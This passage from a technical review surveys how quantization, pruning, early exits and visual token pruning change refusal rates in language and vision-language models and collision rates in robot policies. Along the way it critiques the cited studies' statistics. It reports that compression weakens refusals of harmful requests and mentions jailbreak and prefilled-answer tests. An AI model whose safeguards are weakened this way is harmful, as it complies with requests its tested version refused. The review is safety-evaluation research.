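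*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) shows how much the refusal rate on benign requests can affect the interpretation of a drop in refusals, although its prompts are text only and not matched. Removing layers from small language models cut their refusals of unsafe requests from 66–97% to 29–51%. One unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of benign ones, a gap of 46 points. After pruning and retraining without safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%, a gap of 44 points. The model had become much more permissive but still separated the two kinds of request about as well as before. Elluru and colleagues used the benign twins to trace refusals inside the model, but their figures for each compression method cover only the harmful inputs. The table therefore can't show whether a model became worse at distinguishing harmful inputs from benign ones or less likely to refuse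 inputs of any kind.

### Refusals lost and gained in edge language models

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-only models on the same 100 harmful requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and with the smallest 10% or 20% of their weights removed. It reports how many answers switched between refusal and compliance relative to the 16-bit model, and how many of those switches were lost refusals, but not the refusal rates themselves. The table shows refusals lost / gained per 100 requests, where the gains are total switches minus lost refusals.

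| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |

Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lost the fewest refusals, at most four in any version. Li and colleagues think larger models are better protected against this loss, but Gemma is the second smallest of the six models, and Mistral-7B lost more than twice as many refusals as Gemma at 4 bits.

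They also conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their counts don't support this claim for overall refusal rates. At 4 bits the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46, and at 20% pruning they lost 44 and gained 40. Some of the gains may be false, because the detector counted any answer containing a word such as "sorry", "harmful" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if the model complied and only added a warning.

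The lost refusals still matter to a developer who relies on tests of the full model. Even if the overall refusal rate is unchanged, the compressed model may comply with a request that the full model refused during testing. So a list of test cases that the full model passed is weaker evidence about the compressed model than the overall rate is.

### Why two 4-bit versions can behave differently

Any small disturbance to a model can be expected to switch some responses between refusal and compliance. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) measured this switching in three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Quantizing them to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3.0 to 10.1% of harmful requests but did not significantly change the overall refusal rate.

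Kaya found significant shifts in two of the three models at 4 bits, in opposite directions. When given the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued it in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% at 16 bits. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (34.8%, down from 45.0%), but its refusal rate for benign requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift.

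Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. The rounding error is E = Q(W) − W, where W is the original weights and Q(W) is the 4-bit weights. Kaya built models with weights W + aE for several values of a, so a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, a = ½ applies half the error and a = −1 reverses it. Compliance changed almost in proportion to a, and the estimated change switched direction when the error was reversed. When Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise of equal size, the average change was close to zero. The effect therefore depends on which weights the software rounded up and which it rounded down. At half the error, Llama-3.2-3B was already 5.8 points less compliant, but the probability it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the difference.

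This helps explain why audits disagree. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 versions of six language models. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values. In seven of these, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose. But with Q4_K_M, a different 4-bit format, judged refusal changed by at most 2.73 points in any of the six models. Kaya also found no significant shift with Q4_K_M in the two models that had shifted in another 4-bit format.

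Other results with little or no loss of safety suggest that the effect depends on model size or compression method. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that combining 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations changed attack success against Llama2-13B by 2 points or less, and identifies the 7B version as vulnerable. The 7B version is also the one that fits on edge hardware. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning improved safety because it targeted weights that contribute to unsafe answers. Pruning only the language part of a VLM brought its unsafe rate below 2%.

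The effect of visual token pruning on safety varies just as much. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* compared eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Methods that chose tokens by their relevance to the text weakened safety the most on average, whereas discarding tokens at random left attack success stable at about 53%. For models trained to condense the image into a few new tokens, attack success was lower, at 32%.

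Automatic judges make all of these numbers less certain. Kaya labelled 800 answers by hand and estimated Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33), while the automatic judge put it at 6.2. The estimates differ mostly because Kaya and the judge treated answers cut off mid-sentence differently. Kadadekar had a second language model check 11,470 of the verdicts. It agreed with the first on 89.9% and overturned none of the dangerous cases, which makes losses of 50 or 60 points hard to dismiss as judging errors. Small changes, like those in the VLMSafe-420 table, are much less certain.

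### Small models on blurred images

A model may also fail to notice danger because it misreads the scene. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the 16-bit SmolVLM2-500M, both small enough for edge hardware. On clear images, Qwen answered 44.4% of questions wrongly and SmolVLM2 52.2%. In captioning, Qwen's error rate was 9.0% and SmolVLM2's was 7.8%, but a caption counted as correct if it shared at least one content word with the reference.

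Erol then blurred 100 images that both models had answered correctly, and each model got three of the blurred images wrong. The 16-bit Qwen also made three errors on the same images without blur, so Erol infers that quantization made the model more sensitive to blur. The selection of images could explain this equally well. The 4-bit model scored 100% without blur only because Erol had picked images it got right.

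The models differed most clearly on unblurred images, when Erol asked them to confirm that an object was absent even though it was plainly in the picture. On the caption images, SmolVLM2 wrongly said yes every time and Qwen did so in 14% of cases. On the images from the question set, the rates were 98% and 51%. The convoluted question may explain some of these errors. Still, a robot that asked a model like SmolVLM2 to confirm that no hand was in the gripper's way would get a yes regardless of the image. A confidence threshold would not help with Qwen, which gave every answer a confidence of about 0.999 on a question set where it was right 55.6% of the time.

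Since the two models differ in size, precision and architecture, the comparison can't attribute these failures to compression. Erol did not measure refusals.

### Which part is most sensitive

*Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) quantized one component at a time in five VLMs with 1 to 3.6 billion parameters, running on Jetson Orin boards. Each version was scored on MME, a test of perception and reasoning about images. Storing the language backbone in 4 bits lowered the score of LLaVA-OV-0.5B by 16.2% on the Orin NX and that of PaliGemma2-3B by 3.7%. Storing the encoder or the projector in 8 bits lowered no model's score by more than 2.4%.

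The language backbone therefore looks most sensitive, but Shin and colleagues did not quantize the encoder or projector to 4 bits, so the comparison is uneven. Small differences also mean little, since quantizing the encoder to 8 bits lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 2.4% on one board and raised it by 2.3% on the other.

Two of the five models scored higher with a 4-bit backbone. Shin and colleagues attribute this to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. But Elluru and colleagues describe one of the two, Qwen3-VL-2B, as an ordinary dense model, which would leave only one example of the supposed advantage.

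Speed is a reason to leave the encoder at 16 bits anyway. Converting it to 8 bits slowed it in all five models, by a factor of up to 3.9 on the Orin NX, because the software handles 8-bit encoders poorly on that chip.

Elluru and colleagues applied activation patching to refusals in LLaVA-1.6-13B and found that the projector had more influence than any other single component, followed by attention in layers 13 to 16 of the language model. This fits the early-exit result, where changing the projector's input was enough to remove refusals. Yet pruning half of the projector alone only lowered the rate of coherent refusals from 39.0% to 35.8%. Pruning the 30 most influential components lowered it to 32.5%, about the same as pruning random sets of 30 components (32.6%). A developer therefore can't count on preserving refusals by exempting a short list of "safety components" from pruning.

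### A guard outside the model

If compression weakens refusals unpredictably, a developer could use a separate guard to decide what to refuse. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built one for small language models in *SAFESHIELD*. Its input check combines fixed rules with a classifier and can reject a request before the model runs. Later stages classify the user's intent, look up supporting documents and check the finished answer.

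The system blocked 88% of harmful prompts in one test set, compared with 69% for Qwen3-4B alone. On 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, it reduced successful attacks from 63 to 1. Most of the protection came from the input check, and removing it let 27 attacks through. When Zhou and colleagues recorded the guard's rejections without enforcing them, the share of harmful prompts intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

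The protection also reduced the share of benign prompts that the system answered, from 98.5% to 89.5%. On Zhou and colleagues' own broader test, which included rephrased and indirect requests, the system handled 81% of the harmful or adversarial cases correctly, so the protection is probably weaker in real use than the HarmBench result suggests.

These results suggest that a guard can compensate for some lost refusals in text. Zhou and colleagues did not compare a compressed model with its full version, but the input check does not depend on the model's weights, so compressing the model does not change it. If developers compressed the guard to fit it on a robot, they would have to test it again.

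SafeShield also takes only text as input, so it would miss the phone on the lit cooktop if the instruction were just "put the phone down there". A guard needs the image to catch this, and it can misread the scene for the same reasons as the model it protects.

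## Pruned robot policies that collide more

Compressing a robot's model can change how the robot moves as well as which instructions it declines. Jabbour and colleagues, at Harvard University and the robotics company FieldAI, removed half the weights of three VLAs in the 2:4 pattern and counted safety violations as well as completed tasks. Two of the models, OpenVLA and WorldVLA, control a simulated arm in LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of ten tabletop tasks. Each model attempted every task 50 times. The third, NaVILA, steers legged robots through simulated buildings and was tested in 100 scenes.

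| Version | Tasks completed | Unsafe-episode rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, full | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA, pruned by magnitude | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA, pruned with Wanda | 0.0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA, full | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA, pruned by magnitude | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| NaVILA, pruned with Wanda | 0.0% | 46.0% |

The unsafe-episode rate is the share of runs with at least one violation. The OpenVLA figures come from LIBERO's Spatial set, where the objects stay the same but their layout varies. With 500 runs per version, a rise of 18 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

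The results on a real robot were similar. Jabbour and colleagues trained GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model, to make a Unitree G1 humanoid put an apple in a bin, and then pruned the model by magnitude. It succeeded in nine of ten trials before pruning and in none of ten afterward. Nine of the ten pruned runs were unsafe, with the arms twisting into unnatural poses and hitting the table or the robot's own body.

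### What counted as a violation

In navigation, any unintended contact with an object made a run unsafe. For the simulated arm, one breach of any of five conditions was enough:

- A joint came within 0.1% of its mechanical limit.
- Part of the arm other than the gripper touched something it should not have.
- An object moved faster than 1 metre per second.
- More than 5% of the gripper left the region covered in the training data.
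- More than 1% of the robot's body left a larger region defined in the same way.

The published rates combine these conditions. A gripper that strayed from the usual region without touching anything counts the same as an arm that struck the table, so the rise to 51.6% does not measure collisions alone.

Failed runs also tend to last longer, which gives the robot more time to hit something. Pruning NaVILA with Wanda lengthened its average path from 11.7 to 17.6 metres. If collisions happened at a constant rate per metre, the extra distance alone would raise the share of runs with a collision from 23% to about 32%. The measured share was 46%, so the pruned model probably also collided more often per metre.

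Even the full models had safety violations in about a quarter to a third of runs, so a compressed policy that is "as safe as the original" may still be unfit to work near people. Such rates are not unusual. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and colleagues (2026) found contact in 38.5 to 56.8% of the successful runs of six navigation agents.

### Flat spectra, or feedback?

The same pruning harms language models much less. According to Jabbour and colleagues, Llama-2-70B loses about 3% of its average accuracy when Wanda removes half its weights in the 2:4 pattern. They attribute the difference to the singular values of the weight matrices. Every weight matrix is a sum of simple maps, each acting along one direction, and the singular values give their strengths. If a few values are large and the rest small, deleting small weights mostly removes weak directions, but if the values fall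 off slowly, the small weights also contribute to directions that matter.

The values fall off more slowly in OpenVLA than in Llama-2-7B or the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. OpenVLA's language backbone started out as Llama-2, so comparing it with Llama-2-7B shows the same layers before and after robot training. A flatness index rose from 1.32 to 1.55 in the language backbone and from 0.84 to 0.92 in the image encoders.

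The evidence that flat spectra cause the collapse is only correlational. Jabbour and colleagues ranked the layers by how much robot training had changed their index and pruned 50 at a time. Success fell most when they pruned the most changed layers and least when they pruned the least changed. But the most changed layers may hold most of what the model learned about moving an arm, whatever the shape of their spectra. A more direct test would be to flatten a language model's spectra by training it on something unrelated to robots, then check whether pruning makes it fail too.

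The image encoders also fit the explanation poorly. Their index after robot training is lower than Llama-2's was before it, yet they were more sensitive to pruning. In OpenVLA they hold under a tenth of the parameters, but pruning them alone lowered success by 27.8 points. NaVILA's encoder holds 5% of the parameters, and pruning it removed 40 of the model's 43 points. The index may not be comparable across layers of different sizes. Whatever the cause, leaving the encoder unpruned uses little extra memory and avoids a large drop in success.

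Feedback lets small errors build up over a run, which could explain much of the gap between robots and chatbots even if their spectra do not differ. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of causing no lasting error, a run of 100 decisions goes well 90% of the time. At 99% per decision, only 37% of runs do. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) identifies this feedback as the root cause of failure in VLAs with weights stored in 2 bits.

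In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) distilled Octo, a small robot model, by cutting it from 12 layers to 8 and training the shortened model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). On recorded data, the student's gripper predictions were 99.6% as accurate as the teacher's, and its errors in the direction of movement were the same. But in simulation, the teacher put an eggplant in a basket in 40 of 72 runs, and the student never did. In 24 runs examined more closely, the student grasped the eggplant 11 times but never delivered it.

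More training on the original data did not help. Jia then replaced half of that data with recordings of the teacher's successful runs in the same simulator, and the student completed 18 of 36 new runs, compared with 17 for the teacher. The eight layers therefore had enough capacity for the task but had lacked training on the situations this robot would meet.

### Restoring the largest lost directions

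Jabbour and colleagues' repair, GLUESTICK, needs no retraining. It handles each pruned layer separately:

1. Subtract the pruned weights from the original ones to get the gap matrix, W_gap = W_dense − W_pruned. It holds the deleted weights, with zeros everywhere else.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the gap and keep only the r largest singular values, so that W_gap ≈ U_r Σ_r V_rᵀ. No other matrix of rank r has a smaller total squared error.
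3. Store two narrow matrices, A = U_r Σ_r and B = V_r.
4. When the robot runs, add the correction to the pruned layer's output: h(x) = W_pruned x + A(Bᵀx).

A layer with four inputs and two outputs might have the weight rows (0.9, 0.4, −0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4). Magnitude pruning in the 2:4 pattern leaves (0.9, 0, −0.7, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). The gap between the original and pruned weights has rows (0, 0.4, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.2, 0, 0.4), with singular values 0.6 and 0.2. Keeping only the larger singular value gives A = (0.424, 0.424) and B = (0, 0.707, 0, 0.707). Their product approximates each of the four deleted weights as 0.3.

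For the input (1, 2, 1, 1), the original layer outputs 1.2 and 2.2, and the pruned layer outputs 0.2 and 1.4. The correction adds 0.9 to each, which gives 1.1 and 2.3. For the input (1, 2, 1, −2), the correction is zero, so the pruned layer still outputs 0.2 and 1.4, but the original layer outputs 0.6 and 1.0. GLUESTICK restores the strongest lost directions, which may not be the ones that keep the arm away from a person's hand. Jabbour and colleagues leave selecting directions for safety to future work.

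A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. At r = 500, A and B add 4.1 million numbers to the half of the weights that pruning left, so the repair uses up some of the saving. The table shows what the repair recovers, with the arm results averaged over the four LIBERO sets.

| Version | OpenVLA success | WorldVLA success | Change in arm's unsafe rate | NaVILA success | NaVILA unsafe rate |
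|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.0% | 76.3% | – | 43% | 23% |
| All linear layers pruned | 3.6% | not tested | +13.6 points | 0% | 46% |
| Only language backbone pruned | 28.6% | 6.3% | +8.4 points | 23% | 25% |
| Repaired, r = 500 | 51.3% | 29.6% | +1.5 points | 44% | 19% |

Navigation recovers fully, but with only 100 scenes, the repaired model's slightly better scores could easily be chance. The two arm models average 40.4%, compared with 76.1% for the full versions. Jabbour and colleagues attribute the weaker recovery of the arm models to the precision their tasks need, because a walking robot can stray by metres and still arrive, while a gripper that is a centimetre off may miss the bowl. The strength of the original model also seems to matter. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the repair raised the newer OpenVLA-OFT from 61.2% to 84.4%, but WorldVLA stayed at zero.

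The claim that the repaired arms had 89% fewer unsafe episodes is misleading. The 89% is the drop in extra violations relative to the full model, from 13.6 points to 1.5, not the drop in all violations. A repaired arm still breaks a safety condition slightly more often than the full model did. The two figures also cover different models, since the 13.6 points come from OpenVLA alone and the 1.5 from both arm models. Compared with versions that had only the language backbone pruned, the repair removed 82% of the increase.

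On the Unitree G1, the repair brought the success rate back to 60%, and Jabbour and colleagues describe safety as fully restored. Even if ten out of ten runs were safe, the true violation rate could still be about one in four.

On a Jetson Thor, a newer and larger robot computer than the Orin NX, the full OpenVLA takes 797 milliseconds per action. Pruning the language backbone cuts this to 439 milliseconds, and the repair raises it to 454 at r = 200 or 537 at r = 500. Pruning also cuts memory use from 16.1 GB to 10.6 GB, while the repaired versions need 11.2 GB and 12.0 GB. The advertised speedup of 1.75 times is for the r = 200 version, which reaches 49.0% success on the Spatial set. The r = 500 version reaches 60.2% but runs only 1.48 times as fast as the full model.

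### Why another study found pruning harmless

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RLRC*, also pruned OpenVLA with Wanda and tested it on LIBERO's Spatial set. They removed 20% of the weights, from the language backbone only, but the success rate hardly changed (84.0%, down from 84.7%). This result fits Jabbour and colleagues' tests at other pruning levels. When they pruned only the language backbone, the success rate was 80.8% after removing 30% of its weights, 31.8% after 50%, and 1.2% after 70%.

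With Wanda, the 2:4 pattern itself did little extra damage. At 50% sparsity, the success rate was 31.2% with the pattern and 31.8% when the zeros could fall anywhere. With magnitude pruning, the success rate was 11.0% with the 2:4 pattern and 25.4% with a looser pattern of four zeros in every eight weights. Success fell the rest of the way to zero in the first table because the image encoders were pruned as well.

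Pruning 20% of the weights is harmless but saves almost no memory or time. The zeros are scattered, so the model took up 14.82 GB instead of 14.86 GB and ran at nearly the same speed. Removing whole attention heads and neurons does save memory and time, but at 20%, two such methods cut the success rate to 23.4% and 0.2%. Retraining these models on demonstrations raised it to 84.0% and 82.6%.

Chen and colleagues' RLRC method goes much further, removing 90% of the structures in most language layers. It then retrains the remaining model, first by imitating demonstrations and then in simulation with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO's longest tasks fell from 94.5% to zero after pruning, then rose to 86.8% after imitation and 94.8% after reinforcement learning. The model shrank from 15.0 to 4.0 GB.

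GLUESTICK can only add back an approximation of the deleted weights. Retraining can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, and reinforcement learning also trains the model on the results of its own mistakes. But the full process took about 320 GPU-hours and worked poorly on π0 and π0.5, where the action head shares attention layers with the language model.

Chen and colleagues did not count safety violations. In their reinforcement learning, they penalized the robot for every time step and rewarded it for finishing the task, but did not penalize collisions. A policy trained this way could recover its success rate by moving faster and less carefully.

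### What quantization does to task success

Quantization reduces task success much less than pruning does. In the same tests on the Spatial set, OpenVLA completed 84.7% of tasks at 16 bits, 84.6% at 8 bits and 81.0% at 4 bits. With 500 runs, even the drop at 4 bits could be due to chance. At 5.0 GB, the 4-bit version was smaller and far more capable than the pruned version that GLUESTICK repaired, though pruned policies may still run faster.

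*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with over 180,000 runs of four VLAs. Rounding each weight to the nearest 8-bit or 4-bit level lowered LIBERO success by at most 1.2 points. On LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and other details of the tasks, 4-bit rounding lowered success by at most 2.0 points.

Two methods designed for VLAs did worse. At 4 bits on LIBERO-plus, QuantVLA lost 4.2 points with one model and ActQuant lost 4.9 with another, compared with only 0.2 and 1.3 on the standard LIBERO tasks. At 3 bits, ActQuant lost 5.3 and 8.4 points with the two models tested, and plain rounding lost 4.8 with one of them. *Think Before You Distill* (2026) reports that slight changes in lighting or object position hurt quantized policies substantially more than full ones. Bukhari and colleagues ran quantized and full policies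 on identical tasks and found clear extra losses only for some methods and models.

The tests also exposed two problems that accuracy checks on recorded data would miss. One 4-bit version of π0.5 crashed because a single camera frame produced a number too large for the 16-bit format used in the calculation. The same 16-bit weights scored about the same on standard LIBERO with different inference software but 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-plus, a drop as large as some forms of quantization cause.

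### Violations in quantized policies

Task success is weak evidence of how the robot moved. *VLAQuantBench* (2026), another large comparison of number formats, also treats task completion as the relevant result. Jabbour and colleagues had violation counters and an 8-bit OpenVLA, but they report only the 8-bit model's success rate (84.8%, against 85.2% at 16 bits). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published unsafe-episode rates that isolate the effect of quantizing a VLA.

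The nearest evidence comes from driving. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) quantized the language backbone of Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving model, to 4 bits and left its action head at 16 bits. In 100 simulated drives, the share with a collision fell from 19% to 15%, the share in which the car left the road fell from 41% to 32%, and the share in which it faced the wrong way for its lane rose from 45% to 51%. All of these changes could be due to chance. The team also reused computation from earlier frames, shortened the action head's calculation and retrained that head, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantization.

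*From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* measured how smoothly robot arms moved. Rounding weights to 4 bits raised the jerk measure by 19.5% in π0, 14.1% in a model called MolmoAct and 3.5% in π0.5, while success changed by at most 2.3 points. On one benchmark, removing 5% of π0's weights lowered success by 0.2% but made the gripper travel 46.2% further. These averages cover only successful runs, so they leave out the runs in which the robot probably moved worst. A longer or jerkier path gives the arm more opportunities to hit something, though it is not a violation in itself.

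### Clumsier, or less careful?

The extra violations in Jabbour and colleagues' tests seem to come mostly from lost competence. The instructions were harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse. OpenVLA was trained to imitate demonstrations, without a separate collision penalty whose effect pruning could have erased. Its ability to avoid collisions was part of its skill at copying careful movements. The pruned humanoid's contorted arms also suggest a general loss of control, and weight corrections that did not take safety into account brought the violation rates back down.

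Still, a developer can't predict safety violations from lost success, because an arm can fail a task safely, by stopping short of the bowl, or unsafely, by sweeping across the table. On LIBERO's Goal set, full pruning cut OpenVLA's success from 77.0% to 0.8%, but the unsafe-episode rate rose by only 1.4 points. On the Object set, success fell from 85.8% to 13.4% and the unsafe-episode rate rose by 23.0 points. NaVILA completed no tasks under either kind of pruning, but it collided in 46% of runs under one and in every run under the other.

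To tell the two losses apart, researchers would need a policy that had learned caution separately from its task. SafeVLA, one of the methods in Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety, trains a policy under explicit safety constraints. Researchers could prune that policy and an otherwise identical one trained without the constraints, in steps from 10% to 50%, and count safety violations both per run and per second of movement.

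Suppose both policies complete 80% of tasks before pruning, with violations in 5% of runs for the constrained policy and 30% for the other. If both still completed 75% after pruning but the constrained policy's violations rose to 28%, it would have mostly stopped avoiding violations while remaining nearly as good at the tasks. If success instead fell to 20% for both and violations rose to 30% and 55%, the gap in violation rates would still be 25 percentage points, and a general loss of skill would better explain the increase.

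Researchers could also add random errors to the full model's movements until it failed as often as the pruned one. If the pruned model still collided more often, its errors would be more dangerous than random ones.

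## Robots that choose at run time how much to compute and how much to see

Some robot policies select at every step how many layers to run or which parts of the image to process. Their behaviour then depends on a rule that predicts, before the computation is finished, whether the rest would affect the result.

### When to stop computing

Many steps of a robot's task are easy. In *DeeR-VLA*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the RoboFlamingo policy with language models of different depths and tested it on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out chains of instructions. The 24-layer version completed 78.9% of the tasks, and the 6-layer version completed 75.7% with a quarter of the computation.

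Their own policy, DeeR-VLA, divides the language model into groups of layers and can exit after any group. At exit i, a small action head converts the intermediate result x_i into a movement π(x_i). The policy stops as soon as

‖π(x_i) − π(x_{i−1})‖ < η_i

which means that the latest group of layers hardly changed the movement. If one exit proposes moving 10 mm to the left and the next proposes 10.2 mm, a threshold of 0.5 mm ends the computation there. The rule treats agreement as a sign that the movement is right. But successive exits read the same image and share their earlier layers, so they may agree because neither has responded yet to something in the scene.

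Yue and colleagues choose the thresholds η to maximise task success within limits on average computation, peak computation and memory. DeeR-VLA used 5.2 to 6.5 times less language-model computation than the full policy and performed no worse. An operator can change the thresholds on a robot already in use, which then runs a different policy from the one that testers examined. Under a tight memory limit, the deepest layers never run, even on difficult steps.

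*DySL-VLA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead skips layers in the middle of the network. It always runs the few layers that were found to change the internal activations far more than the rest. These static layers make up about a fifth of the total. Before each of the other layers, called dynamic, a small controller can skip ahead to the next static layer, and an adapter approximates what the skipped layers would have computed.

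How many controllers are switched on depends on how smoothly the arm has been moving. Yang and colleagues measure this over the last five movements A as

C_t = −(1/5) Σ ‖A_j − A_{j−1}‖

In the training demonstrations, people moved steadily through free space but paused and corrected themselves while grasping, so a drop in C usually marks a delicate step. The policy then switches off some controllers and runs more layers. At the first sign of a drop, it also recomputes the current movement without skipping anything.

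This signal comes from the robot's own movements, so it can't reflect a change in the scene until the policy has reacted to it. While the arm is crossing free space, its recent movements are smooth, so the policy can skip the most layers. If someone steps in then and the shortened computation misses them, the movements stay smooth and nothing triggers the recheck.

Liu, Huang and Jiang (2026), in *EdgeNav-QE*, combined early exits with 4-bit weights. They trained OpenVLA to search simulated buildings for objects such as a chair, with possible exits after layers 6, 12 and 18 of its 32-layer language backbone. At each step the robot can move forward 25 cm, turn left, turn right or stop. A small network at each exit gives these four actions probabilities p(a), and the model exits if

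H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) ≤ τ

with τ set to about 0.75. The entropy H is zero when the exit is certain of one action. With natural logarithms, it is 1.39 when all four are equally likely. Probabilities of 75% for moving forward, 20% for turning left, 4% for turning right and 1% for stopping give 0.71, so the robot would move forward without running the deeper layers. The rule trusts the exit's confidence, which can be badly wrong, as with the 4-bit Qwen model in Erol's tests.

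EdgeNav-QE cut the time per decision by 82.7%, from 450 to 78 milliseconds, on hardware set up to emulate a Jetson AGX Orin. Navigation success fell from 84.1% to 81.8%. Most of the time saved came from quantization, since the 4-bit model without exits took 120 milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues attribute 42% of the 910 failures they analysed in 5,000 trials to premature exits. Those failures make up 7.6% of all trials, but the 4-bit model without early exits succeeded only 0.5 percentage points more often. Either many of those runs would have failed anyway, or early exits prevented almost as many failures in other runs. Success is also sensitive to the exit threshold. At 0.75, the model exited early in about 45% of steps. Above 0.8, it exited early in more than 80% of steps, and success fell below 70%. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold for speed and success on validation data, without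 the statistical control of errors described in the section on testing.

### Trained exits and forced exits

All three policies had training for their shortcuts. DeeR-VLA's developers drew features from random exits during training, so that the action head learned to use each of them. Yang and colleagues trained the adapters to imitate the skipped layers, and then trained the controllers. EdgeNav-QE adds a loss for every exit to the loss for the final layer:

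L = L_final + Σ α_k L_exit,k

A model without such training can fail almost completely. When Yang and colleagues skipped layers of OpenVLA-OFT at random, its average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 3.1%, while DySL-VLA reached 96.5%. Some of that gap comes from DySL-VLA's better choice of which layers to skip, rather than from its training.

The chat models that lost refusals after an early exit from the image encoder had not been trained for early exits, so their backbones received unfamiliar vectors. Training a robot policy for its exits makes the intermediate vectors familiar, at least in scenes like those in the training data. But each term in EdgeNav-QE's loss rewards only matching the demonstrated movement. If the demonstrations never show the robot declining a task, this training could restore its skill at a shallow exit but not its caution, much as trained layer skipping did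 in the language models that Li and Harris tested.

### Choosing which parts of the image to keep

The three policies above run the whole image encoder and pass on all of its tokens. Visual token pruning usually selects tokens by attention, the weight that one token gives another when a layer combines them. Pruning saves the most computation when it happens early, but attention is spread widely in the early layers and concentrates on the objects that matter for the movement only in later ones.

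A model also attends to different visual tokens when reading a scene than when acting. In *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in OpenVLA. On average, only about half of the most attended tokens were the same in both stages, and in some runs the overlap often fell below 30%. Their method, VLA-Pruner, therefore keeps candidate tokens from both stages. It estimates the attention for acting from the previous few steps, and they warn that this estimate can be unreliable when attention shifts abruptly.

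Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Pruner*, use an earlier frame to forecast attention in the deeper layers:

1. On a key frame, process every token and store the attention it receives at each layer.
2. On a later frame, run the early layers on all tokens and record their attention there.
3. Match each token to the most similar one in the key frame and copy that token's deep-layer attention.
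4. Compute the score s = (1 − λ)·(early attention) + λ·(copied attention), and keep the tokens with the highest scores.
5. If the early attention no longer resembles the forecast, process the whole frame and make it the new key frame.

ActPrune, the method by Moon and colleagues, first prunes image patches before the image encoder runs, when no attention scores are available. It uses the last action to plot three recent gripper positions and three extrapolated ones on the fixed camera's image. It keeps a five-by-five block of patches around each position, or seven-by-seven if the gripper is closed. If it can keep more patches, it adds anchor patches, whose locations it chooses from the first frame and reuses for the whole run. In the wrist camera's image, it calculates how the view should have shifted and drops the patches that look unchanged apart from that shift. It averages the dropped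 patches in each quarter of the image into one coarse token, then prunes again after encoding.

*When and What to Prune?* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes SAPrune, which removes image tokens in stages across the language backbone. It uses recorded runs to find layers where attention has settled, one in each third of the network. In OpenVLA, it reduces 256 tokens to 128 after the third layer, 64 after the seventeenth and 32 after the twenty-seventh. It keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the action being computed, along with some that respond differently from those already kept, which preserves some information about the surroundings. OpenVLA completed 74.0% of LIBERO tasks this way, compared with 55.1% after a single cut at the third layer.

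### Why quantization interferes with token pruning

Developers may combine token pruning with 4-bit weights to make a model small and fast. *SQAP-VLA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the two interfere in CogACT, another VLA. After the model's weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, its attention became scattered and partly moved to irrelevant regions. The few highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, but the middle of the ranking changed order, so a rule that keeps the top half would keep the wrong tokens. Pruning also makes the model more sensitive to rounding errors because it leaves the model with less information.

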